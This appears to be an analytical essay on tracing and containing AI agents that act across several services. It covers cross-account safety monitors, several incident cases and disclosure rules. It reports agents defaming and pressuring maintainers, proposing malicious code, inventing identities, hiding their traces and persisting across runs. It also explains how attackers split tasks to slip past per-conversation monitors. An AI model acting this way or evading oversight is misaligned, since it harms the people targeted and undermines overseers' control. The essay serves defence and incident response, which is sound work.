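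Officials' remarks this year have offered companies little reassurance. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division warned companies not to run "afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In September the FTC's chairman said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption (full remarks in Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). His suspicion is reasonable, and companies' testimony about the effects of legal uncertainty deserves some discount, because they would benefit from an exemption.

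Private lawsuits are another reason for caution. On 12 September the head of Anthropic called for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development, and the heads of three rivals publicly agreed. Six days later, subscribers sued all four companies, alleging an unlawful agreement (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). That case may well make a lawyer hesitate over any message to a competitor, even though comparing 14 stolen credentials does not directly limit competition the way slowing a product's development does.

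Nothing public suggests that antitrust law delayed OpenAI and Hugging Face in July. They spoke on 17 July, and neither had worked out what to ask. A lawyer's review could delay sharing in the next case, particularly between two developers whose models compete directly. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) has asked the agencies for clear safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity. A short statement from the agencies that the 2014 position still applies, and that it covers agents acting without a human attacker, would remove much of the doubt about sharing indicators without an act of Congress. It would not reduce the legal risk of joint blocking or of exchanging information about customers, and it probably should not.

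## Reaching the developer or operator and stopping the agent

Two services that compare their records can often establish a probable link, but neither can stop the agent. If the developer serves the model itself, it may be able to confirm the link and stop the agent. It may also hold the instructions, tool calls and account behind every run. In the invented case, a search for paste x7Kd2 could lead the developer to one session, then to a customer's account, and then to every other run the customer started that day.

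Anthropic used its records in much this way in 2025, when it identified an attack operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive security.

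### What to ask the developer

A complaint should contain just enough for the developer to search its logs:

| Item | In the invented case | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact time | 14:04:30 UTC, with any known clock error | Limits the search to a few minutes of traffic |
| Distinctive string | x7Kd2 | Can pick out one session |
| Credential | The key's public identifier, or a hash of its secret part | Shows whether the same run used the key |
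| Address and port | 203.0.113.80 | Useful if the developer also hosts the agent's browser or sandbox |
| Urgent question | Is this run still going? | Tells the developer how quickly to act |

A search of the developer's log needs to cover a range of times. The paste's identifier can appear only after 14:04:30, when the paste site created it, but the command that created the paste will appear earlier. If the agent wrote a script and left it running, the command could be hours older.

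A developer that receives only the hash of a credential can't search its text for it. It has to extract every string in the credential's format, hash each one and compare the results. This works for cloud keys, which have a fixed format, but not for passwords. For an Amazon key, it is easier to send the developer the public identifier, which gives no access by itself.

In a useful answer, the developer says which of the four claims it can confirm: the same run, the same group, the same type of agent or the same operator. It also gives the run's start and end times and says whether the run has stopped. If the session shows that the agent was active at other services, the developer should warn those services itself. It can do all this without naming the customer.

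The developer should also say which logs it searched and how far back they go. Otherwise, "we found nothing" could mean that the agent was someone else's, that the logs had expired, or that a script assembled the web address, so it never appeared in the model's output.

### A test of joining accounts inside one provider

Until somebody complains, a developer has to find such connections in its own traffic. Most safety monitors look at one conversation at a time, so they can miss a harmful task that someone has divided among several accounts. Brown and colleagues built an attack of this kind, and at modest false-alarm rates an ordinary monitor caught it only about a fifth as often as earlier attacks. They then built a monitor that compares accounts:

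1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It adds the request to the most similar existing cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If those scores add up to enough, or the new request looks suspicious by itself, a language model reads the entries together and decides whether to refuse the request.

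The researchers hid attacks on security exercises among public recordings of coding and web agents. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with different background traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations wrongly refused |
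|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new monitor added little delay to about 99% of requests, because the slow final step rarely ran. It also caught attacks sooner. At a more sensitive setting, the study's measure of the slowest detections fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4, though an agent can still do considerable damage in that many steps. The monitor also wrongly refused 4.3% of ordinary conversations at that setting.

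Even the lower false-alarm rate, 1.47%, would be a burden. With 272 attack conversations among 27,200 ordinary ones, the monitor would wrongly refuse about 400 conversations, more than the number of attack conversations. The rules in the test were deliberately strict, so a real service might refuse fewer. But real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the ordinary traffic grew.

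Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the system, using 1,159 user identities. They sometimes disguised related pieces of work so that the system filed them separately, and the researchers changed the design in response. Attackers tended to reuse variants of one attempt in several accounts, which made them easier to catch. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can still hide.

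The study measured refusals and did not test whether the conversations in a cluster came from one operator. Two strangers attempting the same public security exercise could easily be placed in the same cluster. A developer should therefore treat a cluster as a reason to compare payment details and login records. A complaint containing x7Kd2 is a much better starting point than a cluster.

### When the developer cannot see the whole run

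A developer that releases a model for anyone to download has no logs of what other people do with it. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, an openly available model held the overall goal, and the monitor received only the pieces of work that model passed to a hosted model. If an operator uses hosted models from several companies, each company has only part of the record. Developers also delete logs, and some agree with business customers not to keep prompts. Billing records may then show that an account was active, but not what its agent did.

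Even a certain link between an agent's accounts can reveal little about its operator, as a case from February 2026 shows. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, and the agent using the account published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes an agent "of unknown ownership" that was trying to shame him into accepting its code.

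The agent had posted a link between the contribution and the blog post, so nobody needed statistics to connect them. It was also fairly clear that the agent ran on OpenClaw, because Willison (2026) noticed crustacean emoji, a common sign of OpenClaw, in the account's profile. But people run OpenClaw on their own machines, so its makers had no central record of who was using it.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent had run on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. A copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post on Longterm Wiki adds that the operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. The operator also kept the agent running for six days after the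 attack appeared, according to the same post. These details come from the operator and are hard to check.

If Shambaugh had complained to one of the model providers, the provider might have found some of the sessions and closed an account, but the operator could have carried on with another provider. GitHub could have removed the agent's account and its blog, which had an address on GitHub's hosting service. Only the operator or the company hosting the virtual machine could switch the agent off completely, and outsiders didn't know who either was.

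### When the tester holds the logs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the logs its investigators needed, but for three days nobody noticed what was in them. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models with internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

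The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff started reading the agent's records within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub.

From outside, the same events looked like the work of several people. The agent had invented identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. GitHub could see the accounts and the proposed code, but AISI's logs showed that one agent was behind them. One account could also contain the work of several runs, because an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents followed them. Investigators therefore could not assume that each account belonged to a single, separate agent.

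Anthropic made the model, but AISI operated it and controlled the machines, so AISI could end the runs directly. Anthropic's record of the model's reasoning might also have been incomplete. The Record reports that the smaller model Anthropic uses to summarise that reasoning seemed at one point to refuse to continue because the plans involved social engineering and taking over accounts. A gap there would omit some of what an investigator most needs, so the tool calls are safer evidence of what the agent did.

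### The order of containment

Once a link is firm, the services, the developer and the operator have six things to do. The usual order is:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the logs, the contents of the agents' accounts and, if possible, the memory of their machines. Save edit histories as well as current pages. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in the UK case, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.
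2. **Revoke shared credentials.** A stolen key can outlast the run that stole it, so whoever issued it should cancel it even if that run has ended.
3. **Warn the staging services.** Ask them to freeze the account and keep its contents, since the files may include credentials from victims nobody has identified yet.
4. **Stop the runs.** End every run in the group together, along with any scheduler that would start replacements.
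5. **Check for survivors.** Look for scheduled jobs, machines that the agents rented or took over, and new runs that have found the old notes.
6. **Tell the affected sites.** Explain what the agents did and when, which indicators to search for, and whether the activity has stopped.

This order works only if steps 2 to 4 take minutes. An agent whose key stops working will probably look for another way in, and a long gap before the runs stop gives it time to find one. If the operator is already cooperating, it can pause the machines first, which halts the agents and preserves the machines' memory for investigators. When an agent is causing serious damage, stopping it matters more than preserving evidence.

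AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, then spent days reviewing the records. It contacted GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had approached. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for earlier cases.

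Affected sites shouldn't have to wait for a full explanation. They can get a two-line warning at step 2, while they still have logs to search, and the details later.

### The cost of blocking one service at a time

If an agent moves to another service whenever one blocks it, and each of four services takes three hours to notice and block it, the last block comes after 12 hours. At July's average of about 160 recovered actions an hour, the agent would have taken about 1,920 actions by then. If the first service also alerted the operator, and the operator stopped the run an hour later, the total would be about 640.

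Each block also gives the agent a reason to change the details that investigators are searching for. In the UK case, the agent considered adopting a new identity after its code was challenged. A service that blocks the agent also stops recording its activity, just when the agent may be appearing on other services for the first time.

A service under attack should still block the agent at once. Hugging Face was right to block the July agents on the 13th, even though the tests that produced them continued until the 19th. The avoidable harm comes from blocking an agent without telling anyone else.

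### Who has to tell whom

Three arrangements now cover at least some of these incidents:

| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it, to the EU's AI Office and national authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments and AI companies, to one another | None |
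| OpenAI's framework, September 2026 | OpenAI, to the public | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines in days. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the code, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. It adds that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit the reporting categories, so an incident with no security breach or measurable harm may go unreported.

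The EU deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so slow correlation postpones them. Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that they were probably its own until 20 July. If the five-day limit applied and ran from that conclusion, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July. A complaint with a searchable string could make the developer aware much earlier, and the deadline would then run from that earlier date.

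The Paris Call is a declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That would cover tests like those of July. On incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text mentions exchanges between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies, which leaves out the owner of a small wiki.

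OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc lists six states and ten companies.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, is the most specific of the three about procedure. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks. OpenAI will publish disclosure-ready cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving third parties, will take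 longer. An incident that spans several independent services will usually fall on the third track, so the fixed deadlines probably won't apply.

They would be a poor substitute for a direct warning anyway. Six business days always include a weekend, and a paste site that keeps its logs for a day will have deleted the relevant ones by then. OpenAI can issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but legal and security obligations may delay the details.

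The six cases that OpenAI published with the framework show how late a report can be. In two episodes, in October 2025 and January 2026, models uploaded material to public file-hosting services, some of which store files only temporarily. OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the six cases during the previous six months, so it may have noticed these uploads only long after they happened. By September the hosts had probably deleted the files and the logs.

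The main criticism is that OpenAI decides which cases qualify for disclosure. Forlini (2026) observes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that a voluntary framework leaves the company free to conceal some cases. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled, but those leaders also work for OpenAI.

OpenAI replies that no industry-wide standard exists. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because it thought the lessons were important to share. He said it hoped they would inform common standards and regulation. OpenAI says it favours disclosing cases even when their significance is uncertain, and wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses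 six new model incidents*, quotes the company's argument that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves".

This is a good argument for publishing something before the law requires it, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because outsiders can examine only the cases that OpenAI selects. OpenAI had also looked at the wiki activity and said nothing publicly until others reported it. If OpenAI promised to respond within a day to any service that sends a time and a searchable string, however important it considers the incident, it would have less control over which cases outsiders can examine.
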